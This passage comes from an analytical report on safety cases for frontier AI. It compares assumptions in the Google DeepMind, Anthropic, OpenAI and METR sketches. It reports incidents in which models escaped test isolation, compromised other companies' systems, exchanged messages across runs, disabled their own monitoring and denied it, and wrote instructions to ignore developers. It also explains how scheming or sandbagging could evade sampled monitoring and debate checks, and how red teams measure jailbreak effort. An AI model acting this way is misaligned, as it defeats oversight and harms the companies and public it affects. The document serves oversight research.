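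Feakins and colleagues at York also disagree with Hilton and colleagues' 2025 paper on safety cases for frontier AI. They read it as implying that arguments from a company's organisation and training culture are relevant only for "low-capability systems". They suggest the opposite, that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more it needs a safe organisation around it.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. For a weak model, a good safety culture might be nearly all the argument a safety case needs, because a careful team would notice and repair its mistakes before they did much harm. It can't be the whole argument for a model that could deceive the team. Culture still matters for stronger models, though, because they need more safeguards and people have to operate them. So as models improve, a safety case still needs an organisational argument, but it has to rely more on other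 arguments too. Neither paper measures how much a company's culture affects the risk.

Feakins and colleagues warn that without a record of careful development, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believes.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known example of paper safety comes from the Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a hot air duct. Changes to the aircraft decades earlier had created the danger.

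Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. He found that a competent safety case would have been the best chance to prevent the accident.

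The inquiry traced the errors to how the organisations worked. Many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. The ministry's project team gave the work to a fairly junior manager with too little supervision. QinetiQ supported the result without having read BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, during which the ministry put financial targets ahead of airworthiness.

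All four of the reviewers' routes concern evidence that a reader can't get from the safety case itself. Someone who looked only at the Nimrod's safety case would have seen a list of hazards, a respected manufacturer and an independent adviser. The accident shows that having a safety case and an outside adviser is weak evidence of safety unless people also did the work the case relies on, though one accident can't show how often organisations fail in this way.

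The "safe anyway" reasoning has a mild parallel in AI, where METR gave some weight to Opus 4.6's first weeks of public use. Those weeks are reasonable evidence against frequent failures, but the Nimrod's far longer record still misled people about a rare failure.

### Errors and checks at Anthropic

In its review, METR looked unusually closely at how well an AI developer carries out its own procedures. METR found some errors, but none changed its overall conclusion.

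One error was in the experiments on suspicious side tasks. After learning of these experiments' methodological problems, METR worried slightly less about the model's skill at such tasks, but thought other experiments in the report were slightly more likely to have undetected problems. METR was right to draw both conclusions. This error made the model look more dangerous than it was, and a different error could make a model look safer than it is.

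A second problem affected the evidence about training. Anthropic had used an AI system to scan its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, for any that might encourage the model to seek power, but the scan failed to run on 4% of them. This would hardly matter if the failures were random, but a scan might fail because an environment is unusually long or complicated, which could also make a harmful incentive harder to spot. Anthropic had people do a basic check of the unscanned environments, which did not seem more worrying than the rest. The check removed much of METR's uncertainty.

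The scan and several of Anthropic's other checks depend on an AI system's judgement. METR recommended using more than one model for important reviews, in case a single model misses something or colludes with the model it is checking. It also suggested that Anthropic attack its own review processes to see what gets past them.

METR noted too that Anthropic monitored only 10% of the use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Suppose that the company picks sessions at random and recognises misconduct whenever it examines a session that contains some. A model that misbehaves in 20 sessions then has a

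0.9^20 ≈ 12%

chance of escaping notice. If it misbehaves in only one session, the chance is 90%. Such a sample is good at finding bad habits but poor at catching a single act of sabotage, so METR recommended monitoring close to 100%.

The review process worked fairly well. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February 2026, and the company revised its report within a week. In response, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but METR reports that the only redaction was a reworded passage about training. The public learned about the failed scan because Anthropic disclosed it to METR and let METR publish it.

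### Lapses at OpenAI

OpenAI had more serious failures in 2026. The worst it has disclosed happened during an internal test of hacking ability, for which it had deliberately reduced the safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A safety case that relied on this test being isolated would have been wrong.

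*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises six more incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September. In one, models in training runs that were supposed to be separate used an internal software store as a message board to exchange requests and answers. This is a failure of the test equipment in the reviewers' sense, because runs that can share answers don't give independent results. In another incident, an unreleased model wrote summaries of its own work that included instructions to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

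Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because models had improved faster than the company expected and because the company lacked sufficient security controls. Many security experts put more weight on the lack of controls and think that basic ones could have prevented many of the incidents.

In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then denied having done so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation. Either way, the agents interfered with the systems that check them, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case had warned that models might.

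Staff can also break a rule without any help from a model. According to the community post *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought of several released GPT-5 models during reinforcement learning. This grading could teach a model to hide its real reasoning, and OpenAI's own policy forbids it. OpenAI found no clear evidence of harm. But if a safety case had relied on monitoring these models' chain of thought, one of its assumptions would have been false without anyone knowing.

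### Who hears about an incident, and when

An incident can improve a safety case only if the people responsible for the case learn of it. In early September, outside researchers reported an OpenAI incident in which AI agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the incident. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

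In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Part of the difficulty is that existing rules were written for other kinds of events. The EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web notes that thousands of odd posts on a wiki don't clearly count as either.

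OpenAI has since set itself deadlines of six business days to publish straightforward cases and 12 to publish those that need a minor investigation. Any employee can flag a case and, if overruled, take it to senior leadership. However, complex cases that involve other organisations generally go on a slower track. The incidents at Hugging Face, the wiki and Medicare all involved other organisations, so the two deadlines might not have applied to any of them.

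The company may also take a long time to notice an incident. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six incidents of 16 September as behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four months to notice it, a delay that no reporting deadline can shorten.

### Procedures that worked

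OpenAI has also followed burdensome procedures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. That judgement obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards before release, so a company willing to bend its thresholds to suit its products would have had an obvious reason to decide otherwise.

Later that month, the company paused the training of its most capable models. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that the company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. The pause shows that the company could stop training, but it came only after a model had gained internet access.

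The best evidence that safety can outweigh commercial pressure is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These examples don't show how reliable the procedures are, because no developer publishes how often staff had to follow a procedure and how often they did. The record is also biased by differences in reporting. OpenAI's list of failures is long partly because it has begun to publish them, and a company that disclosed nothing would appear to have a perfect record. But given these lapses, a safety case can't simply assume that a developer will always do as it planned. It needs an estimate of how often a procedure will fail, and a reason to think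 that the system stays safe when it does.

### Can another document cover governance?

A technical sketch can leave governance to another document. A paper about stealth tests doesn't have to describe the company's management, just as a report on an engine test doesn't have to describe the airline's training programme. This is reasonable if that other document exists, supports the particular claims the sketch needs, and comes with evidence that people follow it.

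Documents of this kind exist, and they have improved. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the first ones only expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a forum post comparing three developers' plans, lists named bodies at each. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, for example, may review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

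That provision gives little support to the scheming inability case, which relies on ordinary oversight of a model's daily work. A council that meets when a model crosses a threshold can't provide assurance that employees read the code written by a model below that threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) comes closer to what a safety case needs. It explains how the company's practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI commits to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that reasoning may no longer hold. It also has a plan for finding, investigating and reporting incidents. But the framework mainly covers models OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, and then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework also describes what the company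 intends to do, so a safety case that cited it would still need evidence that staff had done it.

The guidelines for training runs that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 go further. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the main rules:

- Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
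- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- The company keeps records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter, and gives auditors enough access to check the case.

凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the company should be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as producing training data or grading other models. This would help with the first route to failure, because a fault in one model can spread to others through their training.

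The automatic pause is probably the strongest of these rules, since it works even when staff are busy or reluctant. The vetoes depend more on the holders' character, because they all work for the company whose product they would be delaying. OpenAI also wants performance reviews to hold the leaders responsible for a run accountable for its safety case and for their response to incidents. This could backfire, because a manager whose rating suffers after every incident has a reason to report fewer of them, whereas the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case want staff to be able to report mistakes without blame. Rating managers on how quickly and openly they respond would avoid this problem.

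OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so they can't yet serve as evidence. They do come from the company that has to follow them, which matters because researchers such as Phuong and colleagues can report how a model scored but can't promise how many people Google will assign to code review next year. For this reason, the reviewers recommend that a company itself write any safety case it uses to justify a deployment.

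## Which assumptions recur, and does any sketch justify them?

All six of the main sketches compared below depend on the developer's staff doing their jobs, and none gives good evidence that they will. The table rates this assumption and six others on the following scale:

- **Unstated:** the argument needs the assumption, but the authors do not mention it.
- **Stated without support:** the authors mention it, but offer only an assertion or a plan to gather evidence.
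- **Partly supported:** the authors give specific evidence or reasons that cover part of what the argument needs.
- **Supported:** the evidence or reasons cover all of what the argument needs.
- **Not needed:** the conclusion does not depend on it.

Most of the sketches describe a hypothetical developer, so their evidence is hypothetical too. In the ratings, this evidence counts as real if its description is specific enough to check. "The red team owns no shares in the company" is specific enough, unlike "expert assessment". A dash means no rating.

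| Assumption | Cyber template | Scheming sketch | Anthropic's three sketches | Google DeepMind's case | Misuse example | Debate sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm requires the abilities tested | Partly supported | Partly supported | Not needed | Partly supported | Stated without support | Not needed |
| The tests represent real use | Stated without support | Stated without support | Stated without support | Partly supported | Partly supported | Not needed |
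| The tests show full effort | Partly supported | Partly supported | Stated without support | Stated without support | Partly supported | Stated without support |
| The deployment stays as described | Stated without support | Stated without support | – | Unstated | Partly supported | Partly supported |
| The model stays unchanged | Stated without support | Stated without support | – | Stated without support | Not needed | Not needed |
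| The weights are secure | Unstated | Stated without support | – | Unstated | Unstated | Stated without support |
| The developer is competent and follows its procedures | Stated without support | Stated without support | Stated without support | Stated without support | Stated without support | Stated without support |

No cell gets the rating "supported", so none of these sketches fully justifies any of the seven assumptions.

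The best-supported assumption is in the misuse example, where Clymer and colleagues assume that the people who attack the assistant's safeguards in tests are at least as skilled, well equipped and motivated as the novices they stand for. They give five specific pieces of evidence for this. Among assumptions about a real model, the best supported is that Google DeepMind's stealth tasks reflect the stealth that scheming would require. The outside reviewers found moderate support for it.

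Three assumptions get no support in any rated cell: that the model stays unchanged, that the weights are secure, and that the developer is competent and follows its procedures. The last matters most because all six sketches need it. The only other assumption all six need is that the model makes a full effort in tests, which three of them partly support.

### How firm the ratings are

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* supports most of the ratings for Google DeepMind's case. The exception is weight security, which the paper does not assess as an assumption of the case. The rating for necessary abilities combines two findings. The reviewers accepted that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but found that Google DeepMind had not established that severe harm requires top human-level stealth.

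The other columns are mostly a matter of judgement. Feakins and colleagues support the bottom row in general terms, objecting that the sketches start from a finished model and leave out the organisation that built it, but they did not go through each sketch claim by claim.

Some of the ratings could be disputed. Clymer and colleagues assert that no outsider is likely to be able and willing to remove the safeguards. A reader who takes this to include theft of the weights would change "unstated" to "stated without support". Balesni and colleagues get "partly supported" for full effort because they give reasons, such as research suggesting that current models are far from being able to resist fine-tuning. But they also call preventing sandbagging an open research problem, so a stricter reader would lower that rating. Neither change would raise either rating to "supported".

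The scale also favours imaginary developers, because writing that a developer hired a good red team is much easier than hiring one. An imaginary case therefore meets an easier standard than a real case with the same rating. After working on Anthropic's first risk report, which drew on information from hundreds of people, Bowman reported that real deployments had exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises missed.

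Anthropic's three sketches argue from a model's internal workings, from control measures and from what its training rewards. The forum post *Anthropic three sketches of ASL 4 safety case components* quotes Anthropic's disclaimer that none of them "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". The sketch about internal workings assumes that a model cannot alter its own internal activity to mislead the people measuring it. Anthropic notes that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption, but says it has no clear picture of what the justification would look like.

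### Which assumptions every inability argument needs

Balesni and colleagues list four conditions for using test results to show that a model can't cause harm. The developer must have thought of every ability that could lead to harm, have a test for each, make the tests realistic, and get the model to perform close to its best. These conditions correspond to the top three rows of the table. Balesni and colleagues know of no agreed procedure for showing that the list of abilities is complete, because a more capable model may do harm in a way nobody has considered.

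Claims of completeness vary a great deal in how much support they need. Goemans and colleagues leave three such claims in the cyber template "as an assumption unsupported by evidence":

- Every cyberattack is either conventional or novel.
- A set of test tasks is adequate if the choice of tasks and the pass thresholds are adequate.
- A model can score below its real ability only because the testers did too little to bring the ability out, or because the model was sandbagging.

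The claim about cyberattacks needs no evidence, because "novel" means "not conventional". The claims about test tasks and low scores could both be false. Balesni and colleagues mention a counterexample to the claim about low scores, in which a developer deliberately trains a model to do badly in tests of dangerous abilities. The score would then be too low even if the testers did everything right and the model had no strategy of its own. They leave this possibility out of the scope of their sketch.

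Inability arguments stop working once a model has the dangerous abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, therefore describes both an inability argument and a control argument for misuse. A developer who moves to a different kind of argument replaces the old assumptions with new ones that do similar work:

| Inability argument | Misuse example | Debate sketch |
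|---|---|---|
| The model lacks an ability that harm requires | Getting past the safeguards takes more time than most novices will spend | Serious harm takes more bad actions than the agent will make |
| The test tasks resemble real use | The red team's requests resemble those of real attackers | The judges reward true answers to the kinds of question the agent will face |
| The model tries its best in the tests | The red team tries its best | The model does not avoid winning strategies during training |
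| The model stays as it was | The developer corrects new weaknesses within a month | Continued training keeps the error rate low |

Sketches that rely on containing an untrusted model assume that a red team is better than the model at getting around the controls.

The newer arguments still include inability claims. The misuse example assumes that the assistant can't cause large-scale harm by itself, and that it could raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices in one particular way. The evidence for the second assumption is experts' assessment of ability tests, so the misuse example needs the assumption in the table's top row. Clymer and colleagues also argue that language models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That argument was reasonable in May 2025 but is weaker now that models often recognise tests.

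### How the misuse example measures attackers' effort

Clymer and colleagues describe how to measure the difficulty that safeguards create for attackers and calculate its effect on risk, so a developer doesn't have to assume that the safeguards will deter most attackers.

Threat experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. For each member, the developer records how many requests the assistant has fulfilled after each hour of work. This gives a curve E(r), the time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests.

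Banning red team members' accounts would interrupt their work and make the results erratic, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban.

The next step converts time into risk. Suppose that a novice can use Q answers a day. With an assistant that has no safeguards, getting r answers takes r/Q days. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r) days, and the novice is then assumed to have the same chance of success as before:

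p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

The safeguards reduce the risk because they make the answers slower to get, and some people give up before they have them all. In an invented example, 50 novices a year attempt an attack, each needs 30 answers and can use one a day, and 2% of those who get all 30 succeed. The red team's results suggest that the safeguards add 60 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Novices willing to spend that long | Expected successes per year |
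|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 30 | 40% | 50 × 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.40 |
| Safeguards add 60 days, as the red team found | 90 | 5% | 50 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.05 |
| Safeguards add only 30 days for real attackers | 60 | 15% | 50 × 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.15 |

The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without any assistant and compares the result with its limit.

The red team's skill is so important because, as the bottom row of the example shows, if real attackers work twice as fast as the red team, the safeguards leave three times as much risk as the developer thinks. Clymer and colleagues therefore describe in detail how to get good work from the red team. The developer hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, pays them a bonus for results and drops those who do much worse than the others. The contractors own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer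 the model to pass. They have at least as much information and equipment as a novice would, and may tackle the requests in any order, although a real attacker would have to follow the order of the project.

This evidence is good but incomplete, because the claim is about averages. Suppose that each of 20 red-team members has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within a month, and that each of 1,000 novices has a 1% chance. The red team finds one with probability

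1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%,

but it is almost certain that at least one novice will:

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%.

The average red-team member is ten times as likely to succeed as the average novice, but the red team can miss a weakness that a novice finds. Clymer and colleagues recognise that many more people will look for jailbreaks after release, so they have the red team keep working and let it use anything it finds on the internet or buys on black markets. This deals fairly well with jailbreaks that people share. A novice who keeps a jailbreak secret could avoid this check, but only that one attacker would benefit.

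The time needed to get past the safeguards is measured, but experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage from a success and the patience of novices. The model also makes six simplifying assumptions. Clymer and colleagues write that some of them are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error makes the risk look too high. One assumption is that the number of attempts per year is fixed, but an assistant that makes an attack look easy might lead more people to try. Twice as many attempts would double the risk. A developer could allow for this by starting with a high number, but would have to know how high is enough. The only evidence that the six assumptions are conservative is "expert assessment".

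Making every estimate as cautious as possible would not solve the problem either. Clymer and colleagues warn that a model built this way could raise too many false alarms and burden companies needlessly. They call their own model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

The method suits attacks that take weeks and many requests. If a single answer is enough to cause great harm, the safeguards have to block it, and a developer that needs a month to fix a weakness may be too late. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open question.

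Even with these limits, measurement lets reviewers test their doubts. If they doubt that safeguards deter novices, they can ask for a better red team, rerun the test and see how much the estimated risk changes. Google DeepMind's comparison between AI agents and employees can't be checked this way.

### What the debate sketch assumes about training

The debate sketch concerns an AI agent whose research is too difficult for people to check directly. Buhl and colleagues want to train it to be honest by rewarding it for winning debates. One player argues for an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and an opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a question simple enough for a human judge, or an AI imitation of one, to answer.

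The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has taught both players to play close to as well as possible.
2. Players who play this well give wrong answers in no more than a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the company uses the agent.
4. An agent with this error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The claim that the players have learned to play well requires the full-effort assumption to hold in training as well as testing, meaning that the agent does not hold back. An agent might know a strong counterargument but never use it, to keep people from learning of it. Training can't reward a move that the agent never makes, so its results would stop improving, just as they would if it had found the best strategy. The developer could not tell these two cases apart from the results alone.

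Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule out that a player is holding back, and they call this a major gap. One of their early ideas is to give only that player's opponent more training. If the player's rewards then barely fall, that is evidence that it was not holding back. They also assume that holding back is the main reason the players might fail to reach the best strategy, but they describe this assumption as mostly a hunch and leave the box for its evidence blank.

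One assumption behind the claim about wrong answers is that a dishonest player can't win with an argument whose flaw is too hard for either player to find in a realistic amount of computing time. Buhl and colleagues believe that a new set of debate rules avoids this problem, and they want the safety case to include a proof.

The judges must also be reliable. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but training will teach the agent to exploit any bias the judges share. A developer could test judges on mathematics questions with known answers, though people who judge mathematics well may still misjudge research plans.

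The other blank evidence box concerns stability, the assumption that a small change in the estimated probabilities does not change the answer. This gap is less serious than it looks because, under the rules Buhl and colleagues have in mind, a debate on an unstable question produces no answer. Many unstable questions would therefore make the agent useless, but would not make it dangerous.

### How errors add up in the debate sketch

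This sketch describes its deployment more precisely than any other in the table. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for, say, 12 hours at a time. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The company debates all the agent's actions and retrains it at regular intervals.

Buhl and colleagues express the resulting loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, with a formula. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. Up to a constant factor, the total loss is at most

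ρk√T + ρε′T.

Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision:

ρk/√T + ρε′.

The ρk/√T term shrinks as the system runs longer, because retraining corrects more of its mistakes. But the ρε′ term does not shrink, because it comes from errors that remain even when the agent plays the debate game well. The safety case therefore needs a deployment in which these remaining errors do little harm.

To show this, Buhl and colleagues estimate Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage the research. They cautiously assume that every error does as much damage as it could. Suppose that the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run with an error rate of 0.1%, and that sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The expected number of errors is

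10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

If errors occur at random, the chance of 30 or more in one run is only about 1 in 4 million.

A scheming agent would not make its errors at random. It could make none in two runs and 30 in the next, and still average 10 per run, or 0.1%. The sabotage would succeed without raising the agent's long-run error rate. The safety case therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run, not just on the average. Continued training would help only if the debates caught the errors, and a scheming agent would choose errors that the debates miss.

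The resets matter for the same reason. If the agent could carry a plan from one run to the next, three runs with 10 errors each would be enough. One defeater Buhl and colleagues list is that the agent might interfere with the reset. They add that separate runs might coordinate without exchanging messages, because the same underlying system would reason the same way each time. Another defeater is that continued training may make the agent more capable, so it needs fewer bad actions to do the same damage.

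The company also holds several debates about each finished paper and uses it only if it passes all of them. If each debate missed a false claim 10% of the time, independently of the others, all five debates would miss it only once in 100,000. But a claim that appeals to a bias shared by all the judges could be almost as likely to pass five debates as one.

The argument is also unfinished in places that affect the table's ratings. Buhl and colleagues develop it only for the threat of false research. They state that the agent must not escape from the data centre or send out malicious code, but leave those arguments to a future author. The company would also use a second copy of the system to advise its researchers, and that copy would need its own safety case.

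### Admitting a doubt without answering it

Google DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters that its reviewers listed. Arguably it had noted an eleventh, an arbitrary pass threshold. The reviewers list this as new, but elsewhere they quote the company calling its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". Two of the ten are the same doubt about poor elicitation and sandbagging, listed once for stealth and once for situational awareness. Adjusting the count for these two points still leaves the share at about half.

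Google DeepMind mostly doubted its evidence, while the reviewers more often doubted the structure of the argument. Of Google DeepMind's ten defeaters, five concern the comparison with employees and five concern the tests. None addresses whether severe harm requires situational awareness, or whether lacking just one of the two abilities makes a model safe. Six of the reviewers' ten new defeaters concern these two steps, the level of ability that harm requires, or the wording of the top-level claim. One review isn't enough to establish that authors generally miss structural problems in their own arguments, but it is plausible, because people who have chosen an argument tend to look for problems within it.

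An admitted doubt is better for the reader than a hidden one. If the baker forgot to wash the tin and keeps quiet about it, Anna has no reason to ask. Telling her lets her decide not to eat the cake, but doesn't make it any safer.

To answer a doubt, safety case authors have to give evidence against it, narrow the claim so that the doubt no longer applies, or estimate the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable. Google DeepMind admitted its doubts but did not resolve them. The reviewers suggest, for example, that it narrow its claim to an environment with particular oversight measures, so that the safety case would not apply if the company left those measures out to save money.

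Goemans and colleagues go a little further in the cyber template, suggesting at least a partial remedy for six of their eight defeaters. They leave the other two, slow responses and reluctance to shut down a profitable system, to whoever writes the full safety case. The reluctance is a reason to doubt that the developer will act responsibly, which is the only assumption that all six sketches rely on without supporting it.

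## How can an assumption be checked or safely left in place?

Every safety case simplifies, because nobody can describe an AI system and its surroundings completely. An author can therefore answer many criticisms by saying that an assumption is not strictly true but is close enough. Whether that is a good answer depends on what the assumption is used for. A metro map inaccurately shows straight lines and evenly spaced stations, which makes it easier to find the right train but harder to judge whether to walk between two stations.

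*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* applies the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of "felicitous falsehoods" to safety cases. A felicitous falsehood is a deliberate inaccuracy that brings out something important that the full truth would obscure, and is true enough for the decision at hand. An ordinary working assumption, by contrast, may turn out to be true, and people adopt it so that they can get on with the analysis.

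### The test at RobotCorp

The team behind the fictional RobotCorp rewrote Google DeepMind's argument to show every place where one thing stands in for another. They then examined four simplifications and found that none was a felicitous falsehood, meaning an inaccuracy that can safely be left in place.

| Simplification in Google DeepMind's case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human stealth can stand in for AI stealth | Defeater | Nobody has validated the comparison |
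| Situational awareness has exactly three components | Defeater | The case gives no evidence that the list is complete |
| A model that lacks stealth and situational awareness can't cause unacceptable harm | Defeater | Some harm may not require stealth |
| Oversight works as well on AI agents as on people | Withdrawn | No measurement could count for or against it |

The metro map passes the test because its makers know how much its distances differ from the real ones. Nobody knows how much AI stealth differs from human stealth, so nobody can tell whether the difference is small enough to ignore. An author who calls an assumption "true enough" still needs evidence about the size of the error.

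An assumption that errs on the safe side can stay in place without anyone measuring how wrong it is. For example, RobotCorp assumes that its coding agent is misaligned. This may well be false, but if the agent is aligned, the risk from scheming is lower than the safety case allows for. The debate sketch assumes that every error does as much damage as it could, and that assumption can stay for the same reason.

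Whether an assumption is true enough also depends on the decision. RobotCorp's managers first asked whether they could deploy the agent. The team could not make a case for deployment, so it changed the question to whether the company should keep paying to develop controls and gather evidence. The company can stop paying at any time, and no robot runs the agent's code in the meantime. An unproven estimate of how well the controls will work is good enough for this decision, but not for deployment.

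The team also wants the decision-maker to keep a list of everything they do not fully understand and note whether the decision depends on each item. For example, a manager may not know how a test works, which is harmless if only the result matters. If the decision does depend on an item, the manager has to learn about it, find someone whose understanding they have good reason to trust, or decline to decide.

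The trial was small, with four people working for 12 weeks on an imaginary company. Because all four simplifications failed, the trial is better evidence that the test can expose weak assumptions than that it can recognise harmless ones.

### Giving an assumption its own evidence

An author has three main ways to deal with an assumption that fails the test. In the cake case, the baker could test the tin for traces of nuts, which would turn the assumption that it is clean into a claim with evidence. The baker could also tape the cake box shut and tell Anna not to eat the cake if the tape is broken. Or a friend could watch the baking and confirm that the baker read all six labels.

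One way to check an assumption is to test it, as RobotCorp plans to do by planting harmful changes in its own code and counting how many its checks catch. The plan leaves open what share the checks must catch, but that share should follow from the limits in the rest of the safety case. RobotCorp wants the chance of unacceptable harm over three months to be below 1 in 10,000, and it allots a quarter of that, or 1 in 40,000, to harm from scheming.

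Suppose that all of this allowance goes to harm through the robots' software. Suppose also that physical limits on the robots prevent 99% of the harm from any bad code that reaches them, and that a scheming agent makes one attempt in the three months. The checks may then miss at most

(1/40,000) ÷ (1/100) = 1/400,

or 0.25% of attempts. To show this with 95% confidence, RobotCorp would have to plant about 3 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,200 harmful changes and catch every one. If the agent makes ten attempts, the number rises to 12,000.

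Planting 1,200 changes is a lot of work, but a company could do it. The result would still depend on whether the planted changes resemble what a capable schemer would write, so the team plans to include attacks spread over two to five changes that each look harmless. It also plans to test whether the agent's explanation of a change sways reviewers, by comparing reviewers who see the explanation with reviewers who don't. The limit of 1 in 10,000 is also an assumption, and the team lists the lack of any derivation for it as an open defeater.

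In the first version of its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR objected that Anthropic had not stated clearly enough which abilities a model would need for sabotage, and suggested making claims that a test could disprove. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report, but still found few testable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete.

### Conditions under which a case lapses

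Some assumptions are true now but may not stay true. An author can leave such an assumption in place by naming an observable event after which the safety case no longer holds, such as the broken tape in the cake example.

Anthropic lists the load-bearing claims behind its assessment of Opus 4.6 and similar models. The list is useful only if it is complete. METR found that it omitted the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, which METR says was in Anthropic's 2025 report. Someone therefore has to check each new report for conditions lost from the previous one.

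A condition also needs a threshold. METR noted that Anthropic never specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count against its conclusion that the model has no dangerous goals. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though it didn't check both models in the same way. Without a threshold, a reader can't tell whether such an increase should have reopened the assessment.

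Under RobotCorp's stricter rule, any change to the agent's model version, scaffold or permissions triggers new tests, and until the agent passes them it can suggest changes to the code but not add them. If staff are slow to run the tests, the agent becomes less useful but the risk does not grow. According to 卜's news report, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs similarly require the company to have a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if it discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security weakness. Dynamic safety cases automate part of this work by linking claims to measurements.

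A developer can also ask its customers to check an assumption. Makers of components for cars, railways and industrial equipment list the assumptions under which their safety claims hold, and the buyer has to make sure they are true. The RobotCorp team recommends that AI developers do the same. Google DeepMind could then have told RobotCorp which kinds of oversight its argument relied on, and RobotCorp could have checked whether it had them.

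Conditions of this kind work for model versions, permissions and contracts, which people can observe, but not for the assumption that a model is not sandbagging, because nobody knows of an event that would reliably reveal when that assumption stops being true.

### Confirmation by outsiders

A company often knows whether an assumption is true but does not want to publish the evidence. It can then let an outsider look. For its 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions and asked the company to confirm or deny each one, with a short explanation. It had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5. The assumptions included these:

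- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken it in tests of dangerous abilities.
- The model did not do so much computation between visible words that it could plan complex behaviour there.
- Training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating in its chain of thought.
- The model had no unusual features, such as a notepad shared between many copies, that METR did not know about.

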